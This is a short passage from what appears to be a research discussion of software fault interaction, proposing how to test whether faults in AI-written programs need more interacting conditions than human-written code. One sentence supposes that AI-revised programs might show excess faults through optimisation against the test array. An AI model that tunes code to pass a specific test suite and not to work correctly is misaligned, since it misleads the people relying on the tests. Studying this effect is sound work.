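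In the failure reports, four conditions were enough for at least 96% of failures in every data set. If the same were true of AI-written programs, a sample of 300 independent faults would contain about 12 that needed five or more. Fewer than one in a thousand such samples would contain 25 or more by chance, so finding that many would be strong evidence that the pattern doesn't hold for AI-written code. If the human versions showed the same excess, the cause would more likely be the tasks or the exhaustive testing. If only the versions revised against the array showed it, the cause would be optimisation against the tests. A single reproducible fault that needed seven conditions would show that six isn't a limit for AI-written programs, but refuting the interaction rule would take many such faults.
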